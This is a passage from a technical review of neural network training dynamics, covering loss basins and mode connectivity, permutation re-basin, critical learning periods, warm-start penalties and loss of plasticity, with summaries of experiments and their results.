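The strongest evidence that a basin is related to circuits comes from language models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on ordinary examples by checking whether the sentences share their words, but that shortcut fails on pairs like "The lawyer phoned the banker" and "The banker phoned the lawyer". A diagnostic set of such pairs shows which models depend on the shortcut.

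The models that did worst on the diagnostic set had little or no barrier between them, and the same was true of the models that did best. There was a clear barrier between the two groups, measured on ordinary examples that contained no trick. Juneja and colleagues sorted the models into two clusters using only the barriers, and the clusters predicted the diagnostic scores much better than the sharpness of each model's minimum did. They found a similar split in a task about duplicate questions.

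Models in the better cluster also relied on a shortcut. They used sentence structure, but tended to predict that a sentence implies any shorter sentence it contains as a grammatical unit. The clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary examples, so the basins may reflect more than a difference in strategy.

Juneja and colleagues tracked models during fine-tuning on the duplicate-question task. Some models near the edge of the weaker cluster drifted towards the better one. Models near the centre of the weaker cluster became more firmly settled there, so their early strategy lasted.

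In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) controlled which strategy networks learned by adding to CIFAR-10 photographs a small box whose position indicated the label. Networks trained with a reliable box used it and largely ignored the photograph, while networks trained without boxes had to use the photograph. A simple curve of low loss joined the two kinds of network, but no straight line did. They also proved that a low-loss path always exists if the network has enough spare parameters.

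Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two trained networks, the networks must rely on different features of the input. They note that such a line can sometimes exist even between networks that rely on different features, mainly when the features are similarly complex.

The next experiment tested whether fine-tuning on 2,500 photographs without boxes would remove the shortcut from networks whose training photographs had a box 90% of the time. In the last column of the table, the photograph is random and only the box matches the label, so a high score means the network is still using the box.

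| Fine-tuning | No box | Correct box | Random box | Random photograph, correct box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| Medium learning rate | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| With an enforced barrier | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |

With a small learning rate, the network kept the shortcut almost intact. The box detector probably received little gradient, as with a backdoor whose trigger never appears in later training. The method in the last row adds one loss term that forces a barrier between the new and old weights, and another that pushes internal activity to be the same with and without a box. The network then mostly ignored the box. These are all measurements of behaviour, so the box detector could still be there as a muted circuit.

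### Barriers that reordering removes

A barrier between two networks may only mean that their hidden units are in different orders, as with networks A and B. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves a network to another point in weight space without changing its function. A ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 such arrangements. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that for wide enough networks, nearly all solutions found by ordinary training would be in a single basin if their units were in the right order. *REPAIR* (2022) states the conjecture formally.

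If the conjecture is right, the choices fixed early in training may often be trivial. In the two-unit example, small differences in the starting weights could determine which unit handles the positive numbers. That choice would last throughout training but wouldn't affect what the network computes.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) looked for the reordering of one network's units that best matched another's, comparing either the weights or the units' activity on the same inputs. After reordering, two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights had no loss barrier between them. In simpler networks, the barrier remaining after reordering was large at first and shrank during training. Networks that had shared no training therefore became easier to match the longer they trained, so the first few epochs alone did not determine the result.

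The conjecture has held up only in part. Ainsworth and colleagues found that a barrier remained between ImageNet networks after reordering, and they constructed solutions that no reordering can join, although ordinary training doesn't seem to find them. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports notable barriers between convolutional networks after reordering, and suggests that large learning rates lead to solutions that differ by more than the order of their units. Lubana and colleagues found that reordering didn't produce a low-loss line between networks that used the box and networks that used the photograph. In the models that Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned, the matching procedure left every unit where it was, presumably because all the models came from the same pretrained BERT.

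Being able to connect any two networks doesn't mean that all of them can be put in one basin. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence concerns pairs, and network C may need one ordering of its units to match A and another to match B. The same paper found that a single reordering could align two networks at every step of their training, which suggests that units largely keep their relative roles even while what they compute improves. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) identifies a practical version of the problem. When Ainsworth and colleagues merge many networks, they match each one to the average of the others, but that average may not be in any basin. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that reordering connects otherwise separate parts of the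 minimum in a family of linear networks, but the connecting paths can be curved, so the proof doesn't establish the conjecture even for those networks.

### A single changed weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made the copying experiment far more sensitive by removing the random noise. They trained two copies of ResNet-20 on the same images in the same order, with the same alterations. The only difference was a small change to one copy's weights at a chosen point in training.

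Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a barrier at the end. Changes of the same size made 0.5% of the way through produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only a very large change, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced one. Using a wider, shallower network or increasing the learning rate more slowly made the start of training less sensitive, but doing both didn't remove the barrier. Weight decay made training more sensitive to small changes.

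Reordering the units didn't reduce these barriers at all. Kwok and colleagues can't rule out that a better matching procedure would, but think it unlikely. They also compared activity in the last block of the two networks, using a measure that ignores the order of the units. Pairs with higher barriers had less similar activity, so the changed weight seems to have led to solutions that differed in more than the order of their units.

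These results show that the solution becomes fixed gradually. After the early period, ordinary noise no longer moves a network out of its basin, but a large enough perturbation still can, and the size required keeps growing until late in training.

More training doesn't always have this effect. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five language tasks, the version pretrained longest had the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in OLMo, a larger language model. A pretrained model can therefore be stable on its original task but unstable when fine-tuned on a new one. This may be why Juneja and colleagues found two basins where earlier work on images had found one.

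### What can change inside a basin

Networks in the same basin can contain different circuits, so an early choice of basin is not good evidence that early circuits survive. Musat's two-weight model of addition shows this. With the weights (0, 2), the model uses only the second number, and with (2, 0) only the first. Every mixture of the two also has weights that add up to 2, so the loss is zero all along the line between them and there is no barrier. The network can therefore go from using only one input to using only the other without leaving the basin, passing through correct addition at (1, 1).

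Something similar holds for full-sized networks. Kirichenko and colleagues made their Waterbirds network rely much less on the background by retraining only its last layer. For a fixed set of features, the usual classification loss is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so along the straight line from the old layer to the new one, the loss never exceeds the higher of its two endpoint values. No loss barrier therefore separated the network that relied heavily on the background from the one that relied on it much less.

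Juneja and colleagues also found that the weaker of their basins contained better strategies than those the trained models had learned. When they mixed two models that each relied on shared words, the result had a considerably lower loss on the diagnostic pairs than either model, though its accuracy didn't always improve.

Grokking may be the most extreme case. If weight decay moves a network through solutions that fit the training data about equally well, as Boursier et al. and Musat propose, the network can replace its memorized answers with a general rule without its training loss rising much. That path may curve, so there could still be a loss barrier on the straight line between the memorizing network and the final one. But if researchers copied a network after it had memorized its data and before its test accuracy jumped, then trained the copies separately and found no barrier between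 them, both copies could still have lost the memorized answers they started with.

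## Do networks have critical periods, and what do they leave behind?

The copying experiments gave both copies the same early training. Researchers can also change the early training by showing a network deficient data first and good data afterwards. If the network never catches up with one trained on good data throughout, it has a critical period, an early stretch of training in which deficient data causes damage that later good data does not repair. The term comes from biology, where a kitten with one eye covered early in life permanently loses vision in that eye.

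### Blurred photographs first

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs. They blurred each photograph by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. After a chosen number of epochs they switched to the sharp originals for another 160 epochs, so every network had the same amount of training on sharp photographs.

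If the blur lasted beyond about epoch 40 to 60, final accuracy was much lower. In the worst cases the error rate was three times that of a network trained only on sharp photographs. The researchers also blurred the photographs for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The damage was greatest around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and a late blur did little or no harm.

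Other early deficits did much less harm. Networks trained first on upside-down photographs, or with the category labels swapped, soon recovered. An upside-down photograph still has sharp edges and fine texture, so detectors for these remain useful after the switch to normal photographs. Replacing the photographs with random noise did some lasting damage, but less than blur, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. The harm from blur therefore seems to come from what the network learned from the blurred photographs as well as from what it missed.

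Some of that learning was visible in the finished weights. Networks trained on sharp photographs developed first-layer filters that respond to fine detail. Networks that switched to sharp photographs late had only smooth filters, even after 160 epochs of training on them.

### Fisher information

Achille and colleagues explain the critical period through Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. They track the total over all weights:

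F = average of ‖∇ ln p(y | x)‖²

Here p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to label y for input x, the gradient is with respect to the weights, and y is sampled from the network's own predictions. Slightly changing a weight with low Fisher information has almost no effect on the output.

Fisher information rose steeply early in training, then fell while accuracy kept improving slowly. The network's sensitivity to 40 epochs of blurred images followed much the same curve. Achille and colleagues conclude that the network first builds strong connections and then discards redundant ones, after which it can no longer redistribute the work among its layers. In a network trained on sharp photographs, most of the Fisher information was in the middle layers. Training on blurred ones moved it towards the top layers. The middle layers partly recovered their share if the blur ended early, but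 not if it lasted until epoch 100.

The fall in total Fisher information is weak evidence that the network discarded anything, because Fisher information can fall just because a network becomes more confident. For a network with one weight, two possible labels and an input of 1, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first label. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the Fisher information falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, a factor of about 25. The comparison between layers is more convincing, because it uses each layer's share of the total.

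### A window that the learning rate closes

The networks in these experiments may have failed to recover partly because their later training steps were too small. The learning rate fell by 3% every epoch, so a network that switched to sharp photographs at epoch 100 did so at less than 5% of the initial rate.

Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate of 0.001, though over a longer time. In the main experiment, the rate started at 0.05 and took about 128 epochs to fall that low. The constant-rate experiment rules out a falling rate as the only cause, but it doesn't show that the damage would last at a high learning rate.

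Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment but reset the learning rate to its initial value when the blur ended. This almost closed the gap, and higher restart rates gave better final accuracy. Pawlak also connects critical periods with the loss of plasticity in networks that train on part of the data first. The study is short and uses one dataset, but it casts serious doubt on the claim that the damage is permanent. It measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the smooth filters disappeared.

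### Critical periods in linear networks

A network can have a critical period even if its learning rate never falls. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto showed this in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), using networks whose layers only multiply and add, like those that Saxe and colleagues solved.

Their first network had two pathways, A and B, whose outputs it added together. They temporarily stopped B from learning, to simulate covering one eye. Blocking B early left A with all the features permanently, while blocking it late changed nothing. Blocking B in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned.

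The equation from Saxe and colleagues shows why. Suppose each pathway has two layers, and let a and b be what A and B contribute to a pattern of strength s. Then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a − b)

τ db/dt = 2b(s − a − b)

Both contributions grow by the same percentage at any moment, so the ratio between them never changes while both pathways are learning. A block on B lets A get ahead, and B can't close the gap afterwards. With s at 4 and both contributions starting at 0.001, the results are:

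| Block on pathway B | Final contribution of A | Final contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| First 0.25τ | 3.52 | 0.48 |
| First 0.5τ | 3.93 | 0.07 |
| First 1τ | 4.00 | 0.002 |
| After the pattern is learned | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When the shortest block ends, A has learned less than 0.2% of the pattern, but this head start determines most of the outcome. In deeper networks, the larger contribution also grows by a larger percentage, so the gap keeps widening after the block ends.

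The network still learned the correct outputs in every case, so early training affected only where it stored them. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) makes the related objection that the effect comes from a winner-take-all contest, which the researchers set up by disabling one half of the network, and that this differs from a whole network becoming harder to train.

Kleinman and colleagues did find lasting errors in their second experiment. The network had to fill in a 100 × 100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries. The table had rank 5, meaning it could be built from five independent patterns. Training first on a different table, of rank 10, made the network worse at filling in the rank-5 table, and longer training on the first table did more harm. Training first on a table of rank 2 or 5 did no harm.

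The network kept the extra patterns from the first table because the known entries in the second could not rule them out. With 4,000 known entries, it ended up with exactly five patterns, however long it had trained on the first table. The old structure therefore lasted only where it was consistent with the new data. Kleinman and colleagues used a constant learning rate in this experiment, and nothing in the network changed with age, so a critical period does not require biologically timed changes.

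### When weight decay has to act

In grokking, weight decay has its effect after the network has memorized its training data. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) found almost the reverse in photograph classifiers. Networks that had weight decay for only the first 100 of 200 epochs did about as well as networks that had it throughout. Starting decay at epoch 50 gave a test error of 7%, compared with 5% when decay was used from the start.

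They also applied decay for only 50 epochs at a time:

| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in test accuracy over no decay |
|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 1.92 points |
| 25 to 75 | 1.39 points |
| 50 to 100 | 0.24 points |

The weights still changed when weight decay started or stopped late, so the networks weren't simply stuck. Results were similar without batch normalization, which makes a network's output insensitive to the overall size of its weights.

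These experiments also complicate the account based on Fisher information. Weight decay raised the early peak in Fisher information, and networks with higher peaks had better final accuracy. Blur raised Fisher information too, but made accuracy worse.

Part of the conflict with grokking may come from the learning rate. Golatkar and colleagues also lowered it by 3% per epoch, which made weight decay very weak late in training. Their optimizer used momentum, which makes each step about ten times as effective. If we include that effect but ignore the gradients, decay would shrink an unused weight to roughly 0.6% of its size over the first 50 epochs, but only to about 74% over the last 100. In the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, decay alone would shrink an unused weight to about 1% of its size during the 4,600 steps of cleanup.

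That can't be the whole explanation. Decay that started at epoch 50 could still have shrunk an unused weight to about 25% of its size, yet the networks gained almost nothing from it. They may have had no better circuit to switch to. In modular addition, the more efficient general circuit has already formed when cleanup starts, but a photograph classifier trained for 50 epochs without decay may not contain one.

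"Late" also means different things in the two kinds of experiment. In grokking, the weight decay that matters comes after memorization but before the general solution takes over. A photograph classifier learns useful features from the start, so the corresponding stage may fall within its first 50 epochs. The findings are consistent after that stage, since the network that had grokked balanced brackets also lost almost nothing when weight decay stopped. A direct test would be to raise the learning rate again when late weight decay begins. Golatkar and colleagues tried a constant rate, but those networks had nearly twice the usual test error, so the results were inconclusive.

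### Traces of a lost language

A network can fully recover its accuracy and still retain a latent trace of its early training. The clearest example is *Lost but not erased*, in which speech recognition models relearned German faster. The researchers trained the models on one language for up to 8,400 updates, then switched them abruptly to another. They kept the learning rate from falling late in training to rule out small update steps as the reason the trace survived.

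In the main example, a model switched from German to French. To test its remaining German, the researchers connected the part that processes sound to the old German part that turns sound into text. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as with scrambled input (25.4%). On French, the model eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French. Judged by its answers, the model had lost its German completely, and having learned German did not hurt its French.

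The researchers then measured how similar the model's internal activity was for each pair of 500 German recordings, and compared the resulting pattern with that of a model trained only on German. The switched model stayed slightly closer to the German model than a French model would be. This trace levelled off after about 15,000 updates on French instead of fading, and it was almost entirely in the lowest four of the 12 layers that process sound.

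The trace was small, at 8.3% (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%) on a scale that apparently runs from the similarity between models of different languages to the similarity between models of the same language. Models that had switched from English to French scored 6.3% (interval 2.4% to 10.2%). Because the intervals overlap so much, this measure can't separate a memory of German from features that German and English share.

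Relearning separates them better. The saving was 14.3% over French-only models (interval 12.3% to 16.2%) and 12.8% over models that had started on English (10.9% to 14.8%), so most of it depended on early exposure to German in particular.

Swapping the lowest four layers between switched and French-only models reduced this advantage in relearning German more than any other layer swap. After the swap, the models adjusted briefly to French before relearning German. The researchers write in the abstract that the advantage disappeared, but in the main text they claim only that the swap removed a significant fraction of it.

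### Do the lowest layers resist change?

The researchers explain the trace by entrenchment, meaning that an early structure resists change because later structures depend on it. The lowest layers detect basic features of sound, and the higher layers build speech sounds and words from them. A change to a low layer can disrupt all the layers above it, so it can do more damage than a change to a high layer. This could also explain why image classifiers recover from upside-down photographs but not from blur, which affects the small features that early layers detect.

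However, the experiments show where the trace is but don't explain why it stayed there. Basic sound features learned from German may also work well for French, in which case French training would change them little, whether or not anything depends on them. The extra patterns in the table-filling network survived for a similar reason. To test for entrenchment, researchers could check whether low-level features change more easily when fewer later layers depend on them.

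The effect of longer exposure also fits poorly with entrenchment. The trace was largest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language, then declined slowly in three of the four language switches tested. If dependence protects early features, giving higher layers more time to build on them might strengthen the trace. Most conditions had only about three random seeds, so this pattern is uncertain.

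### Language models that forget their first language

Text models don't seem to have a critical period for language under ordinary training. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on German or Finnish and then on English, with 600 million tokens of each language. These models generally did as well in English as models that learned both languages from the start, or better, whereas a human-like critical period would be expected to make them worse.

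The models also quickly lost their first language after the switch. The loss was still large when they had trained on that language for 48 epochs instead of 6.

The researchers could produce both human-like effects by making the weights harder to change. They used elastic weight consolidation, which in its usual form adds this penalty to the loss on the second language:

λ · Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is a weight's value at the end of training on the first language, F_i is its Fisher information and λ sets the penalty's strength. The weights that matter most to the first language are therefore the hardest to change. Models trained with the penalty kept much of their first language and learned the second less well.

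Constantinescu and colleagues restarted the learning rate when they switched languages, and they acknowledge that this may have hidden a critical period. Pawlak's result makes that a serious possibility. Constantinescu's group also measured how well the models performed in the first language, but not whether they could relearn it faster than a model that had never seen it. The group's results are evidence against a lasting ability, but they don't rule out a latent trace like the one in the speech models.

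Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, reached a similar conclusion with HuBERT, a speech model that learns from audio without transcripts. They tested whether it could tell apart English sounds, such as the vowels in "dig" and "dog". Models that started English later generally did no worse than those that started earlier, and often did better. When English came first, models that trained on it longer lost more of this ability after switching to another language.

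However, models that had first learned Japanese or French did worse in English than models trained only on English for the same number of steps, and the gap was largest after brief exposure to the first language. Koga and colleagues note that the switched models also went through an extra round of HuBERT's training procedure, which may explain part of the gap. They used only two random seeds.

In text models, early training may leave its trace in different layers. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026) compared an English model with versions trained further on German or Finnish. The two transformer layers examined still represented English sentences much as before, but the embedding layer, the lowest one, had changed so much that its similarity to the original was negative. The study used 20 test sentences per language and at most two epochs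 of further training, so it is weak evidence about what lasts, but it suggests that the lowest layer isn't always the most resistant to change. A text model's embeddings represent particular words or parts of words, which differ greatly between languages, while many basic sound features are shared.

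## Why does training on part of the data first make a network worse?

The critical-period experiments began with blurred photographs, which favored learning the wrong features, but starting with good data can also make a network worse. A network trained on half of its data and then on all of it is often less accurate on new examples than one trained on all the data from random weights. Researchers call it a warm start when training begins from weights already trained on earlier data, and a cold start when it begins from random weights.

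There are two broad explanations. The first, interference, is that circuits from the earlier stage remain in the weights and hold back the learning of better ones. The second, lost capacity, is that earlier training has left the weights in a state that gradient descent can no longer change usefully, whatever the old circuits compute. Only interference requires an old solution to survive and still affect learning.

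### Half the photographs, then all of them

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split three sets of images at random into equal halves. They trained one network on the first half until it had converged, then on both halves together. Another network trained on both halves from random weights. In their main example both fitted the training images perfectly, but the warm-started network did worse on held-out images. These are the held-out accuracies with the Adam optimizer:

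| Model | Images | Cold start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Three-layer network | SVHN | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

A ResNet trained on half of CIFAR-10 reached 70.5% accuracy. Adding the other half of the images raised this warm-started network to 74.4%, while a network trained on all the images from the start reached 78.0%.

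Training on part of the data first hardly hurt logistic regression. Its loss is convex, so training moves toward the same lowest loss wherever it starts. But a deep network can fit the same photographs in many ways, and its starting weights affect which one it learns.

Ash and Adams then varied the learning rate and batch size in both stages. Some warm-started networks matched the cold-started ones, but they took just as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with the weights they had started from. These networks had apparently overwritten most of what they learned in the first stage, though this evidence is correlational, and large learning rates can improve generalization for other reasons. A penalty on large weights didn't close the gap. At its strongest setting, it raised accuracy with plain gradient descent to 72.7% after a cold start and 63.9% after a warm one,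 although both figures varied a lot between runs.

### Shrinking the old weights

The remedy that Ash and Adams found is very simple. Whenever new data arrive, they reset every weight to

w_new = λ · w_old + noise

with λ between 0 and 1, and then continue training. At λ = 1 without noise this is a warm start, and at λ = 0 it is a cold one. They tested it on a ResNet that received CIFAR-10 photographs in batches of 1,000. With λ at 0.6, the network was as accurate as one retrained from scratch after every batch, and it trained much faster. Smaller values of λ did even better than retraining from scratch.

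Shrinking a network's weights can lower its confidence without changing its answers. In a three-layer ReLU network without constant terms or batch normalization, a λ of 0.6 multiplies every score by 0.6³, or 0.216. In a two-class task, a photograph that the network had fitted with a margin of 10 then has a margin of 2.16. The gradient of its loss with respect to the margin grows roughly 2,000 times in size, from 0.00005 to about 0.10, so the old photographs affect training again. In the warm-started ResNet, gradients from the new half of the data were much larger than those from the old half, and shrinking the weights and adding noise made them similar.

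Shrinking a warm-started network's weights improves it, even though this weakens what it had already learned. That would be unlikely if the network lacked data or units, so the obstacle must be in the values of the weights. The mere presence of the old solution can't be the obstacle, because the network keeps its old answers after shrinking. But shrinking both weakens old circuits and restores gradients, so we can't tell from this result whether the obstacle was interference or lost capacity.

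Applying only part of the remedy gives a little evidence about the cause. Shrinking only the last layer also makes the network less confident, but it didn't help. Neither did penalizing confident answers during training. Adding noise without shrinking raised accuracy from 50.8% to 54.4%, close to the 55.2% of a cold start, but training then took 165 minutes instead of 34. Restoring the gradients of old examples is apparently not enough unless the earlier layers also become easier to change.

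### Memorized examples that stop teaching

*DASH* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that memorization is the cause. In the paper's model of learning, a photograph contains features it shares with others of its class, such as a cat's face, and its own noise, such as the grass behind the cat. The network learns the most common feature among the photographs it still gets wrong, as long as enough of them contain it. When no remaining feature is common enough, the network memorizes the leftover photographs by their noise, and after that, those photographs supply no gradient.

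Suppose a network learns a feature only if at least 50 unsolved photographs contain it, and each batch of 1,000 includes 30 photographs that need it. A warm-started network memorizes the first 30. When the second batch arrives, those 30 are already solved, leaving only 30 unsolved photographs that need the feature, and the network memorizes them too. A cold-started network starts with all 60 unsolved, so it learns the feature. Shin and colleagues prove that in their model a warm start never gives higher accuracy than a cold one, and gives strictly lower accuracy once enough batches have arrived.

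This is a form of interference. The memorized entries keep the loss low on examples that would otherwise have taught the network something general, so they do harm even if they don't give wrong answers to new photographs.

If memorizing is the problem, a warm start should be safe as long as the first stage ends before memorization begins. Shin and colleagues trained networks on half of CIFAR-10 for different lengths of time. They saw no harm until accuracy on that half reached about 50%, after which longer training did more damage. But Ash and Adams found damage after only a few epochs, so it isn't clear that a network has to memorize before the damage occurs.

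The account also suggests a better remedy, which is to shrink memorized noise and spare the shared features. Shin and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between each neuron's incoming weights and the direction in which the current gradient would move them. The similarity is 1 if the gradient would enlarge the weights without changing their direction, and negative if it would reduce them. The researchers then multiply the weights by the similarity or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. With a minimum of 0.3, a similarity of 0.8 shrinks a neuron's weights to 80% of their size, and a similarity of −0.2 shrinks them to 30%.

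They added the data in 50 batches and trained to 99.9% training accuracy each time. Final test accuracies for a ResNet-18 with plain gradient descent were:

| Images | Cold start | Warm start | Uniform shrinking with noise | Selective shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 25.7% | 9.6% | 34.3% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.3% | 63.5% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5% | 25.1% | 50.1% | 58.0% |
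| SVHN | 86.3% | 84.0% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Selective shrinking did best everywhere, so something from the earlier stages was worth keeping. It beat a cold start by 20 points on Tiny-ImageNet, although in the theory even keeping every feature and forgetting all the noise only matches a cold start. These networks trained without weight decay, a learning-rate schedule or data augmentation (random alterations to each photograph, such as flips and crops). When Shin and colleagues added such techniques, selective shrinking came close to a cold start but no longer beat it.

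With those techniques, the problem may be smaller than it looks. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* reports that warm starts don't harm generalization under standard training schemes that include data augmentation. That would fit the memorization account, since a network has a harder time memorizing a photograph by its noise when the photograph changes on every pass.

### Networks that still train well

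Lost capacity would seem to make it hard for a warm-started network to fit its training data, so checking how well it fits that data is a direct way to separate the two explanations. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested this with four kinds of network in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*. In the hardest condition, they trained networks on 10% of the data with half of the labels randomized, then on all of the data with correct labels. Both these warm-started networks and cold-started ones reached nearly perfect training accuracy, but the warm-started ones did much worse on new examples.

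They then applied four methods designed to keep networks trainable, including one that recycles inactive neurons, one that pulls the weights back towards their starting values, and the penalty on large scores that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed against gradient starvation. All four made the training loss fall faster, but none improved accuracy on new examples. A penalty on large weights, data augmentation and shrinking towards the starting weights did improve that accuracy. Shin and colleagues likewise found that reviving inactive neurons didn't help in their setting.

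I think this is good evidence that losing the ability to fit new data is not what makes warm-started networks worse. They may still lose the ability to form new features, even if they can memorize new examples.

Lee and colleagues also tried a remedy that adds no new random weights. They keep a slow-moving average of the network's past weights and periodically reset the network to it. This worked about as well as methods that restore part of the random starting weights. If worn-out units were the problem, resetting to an average of past weights would be unlikely to help.

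Their results don't entirely support Shin and colleagues' account, though. When the first stage used the whole dataset, more wrong labels in that stage led to lower final accuracy. Correcting a memorized wrong label gives the example a large gradient, so the network should have started learning from these examples again, yet the harm remained. The penalty on large scores should also have kept old examples supplying gradient. The lack of gradient from memorized examples is probably only part of the cause.

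### Agents that learn too much from their first experiences

In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent that acts in an environment, and it learns from the rewards the agent receives. The agent's experiences are usually stored in a replay buffer and reused for training, so early experiences are used more often than recent ones. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case of this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, then made 100,000 updates on them before resuming normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

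Bad early training also leads an agent to collect bad data, which might explain why it keeps performing poorly. In a test of this explanation, a new agent with random weights trained on the stored experiences of an agent that had failed because it made nine updates per step. The new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data was good enough, and the first agent's weights had prevented it from learning from that data.

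Their cure is to reset some layers to random weights from time to time while keeping the replay buffer. Averaging over the middle half of the scores, they got:

| Learning method and tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

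Resets helped most when the agent trained heavily on each experience. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's score. Also emptying the replay buffer was very harmful, because the agent then had nothing to relearn from.

On the Atari games, resetting only the last layer worked best. The earlier layers had gone through the same biased training, but what they had learned was still useful. In image classifiers, however, Ash and Adams found that shrinking the last layer alone didn't help, and Lee and colleagues found that resetting the final part of a network helped only in the design where that part held a relatively large share of the weights.

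The experiment with the new agent can't separate interference from lost capacity, because random weights contain neither old circuits nor worn-out units. Some of the failures look more like an inability to learn than interference. In one task, an agent reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but did not improve. In another, its estimates of future reward grew far too large and did not come down after hundreds of thousands more steps. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such runaway estimates as one cause of severe plasticity loss, so findings about agents may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests more broadly that the bias towards early experience could itself result from lost plasticity.

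### Thousands of tasks in a row

Lost capacity is much clearer when the tasks keep changing. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) made a long series of equally hard tasks by pairing ImageNet categories, such as cats and houses. They trained a network on 1,200 photographs of one pair, tested it on 200 others, and moved on to the next pair. Networks reached up to 88% correct on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, or worse.

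In another experiment, they first trained a ResNet-18 on five CIFAR-100 categories, then added five more at a time while keeping all the old photographs. They used augmentation, weight decay and a learning rate that restarted with each addition. At first, the network beat one retrained from scratch, but it fell behind after about 40 categories, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. These standard methods may therefore protect a network through a few additions of data but not through many, although here, unlike in the warm-start experiments, the categories changed as well. Each network did equally well on early and late categories, so it was not biased towards those it had learned first.

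Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline with a method they call continual backpropagation. For each hidden unit it keeps a running estimate of usefulness:

u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. Every so often, the method takes the least useful unit in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Because of those zeros, the new unit doesn't disturb the network's answers until training finds a use for it. A new unit is also exempt from replacement for a while, since its usefulness starts at zero. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method replaced about one unit of a 512-unit layer every 200 steps, which was enough to remove the loss of plasticity altogether.

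Continual backpropagation leaves strongly active units alone, so the network kept the circuits it relied on and still learned new categories. This favours lost capacity over interference as the explanation, at least for long sequences. The discarded units could have been remnants of old circuits, since a circuit with tiny outgoing weights also gets a low score. But such remnants have almost no effect on the output, so they could hardly have interfered except by using up capacity.

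Recycling idle units fixes networks that have been trained on many tasks in sequence but does little for a network after a single warm start. Both problems are called "loss of plasticity", but they probably have different causes.

### Four proposed causes

Inactive units are the most obvious candidate explanation. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input gets no gradient on its incoming weights, so it can't recover unless the layers before it change. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the number of units active less than 1% of the time rose quickly. When Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, most units became dormant and performance collapsed after about 3 million steps, even though the task never changed. Replacing units prevented both problems. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* adds evidence that deep linear networks, in which no unit can switch off,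 don't lose plasticity. However, Lee and colleagues found no consistent relation between the share of active units and test accuracy after a single warm start.

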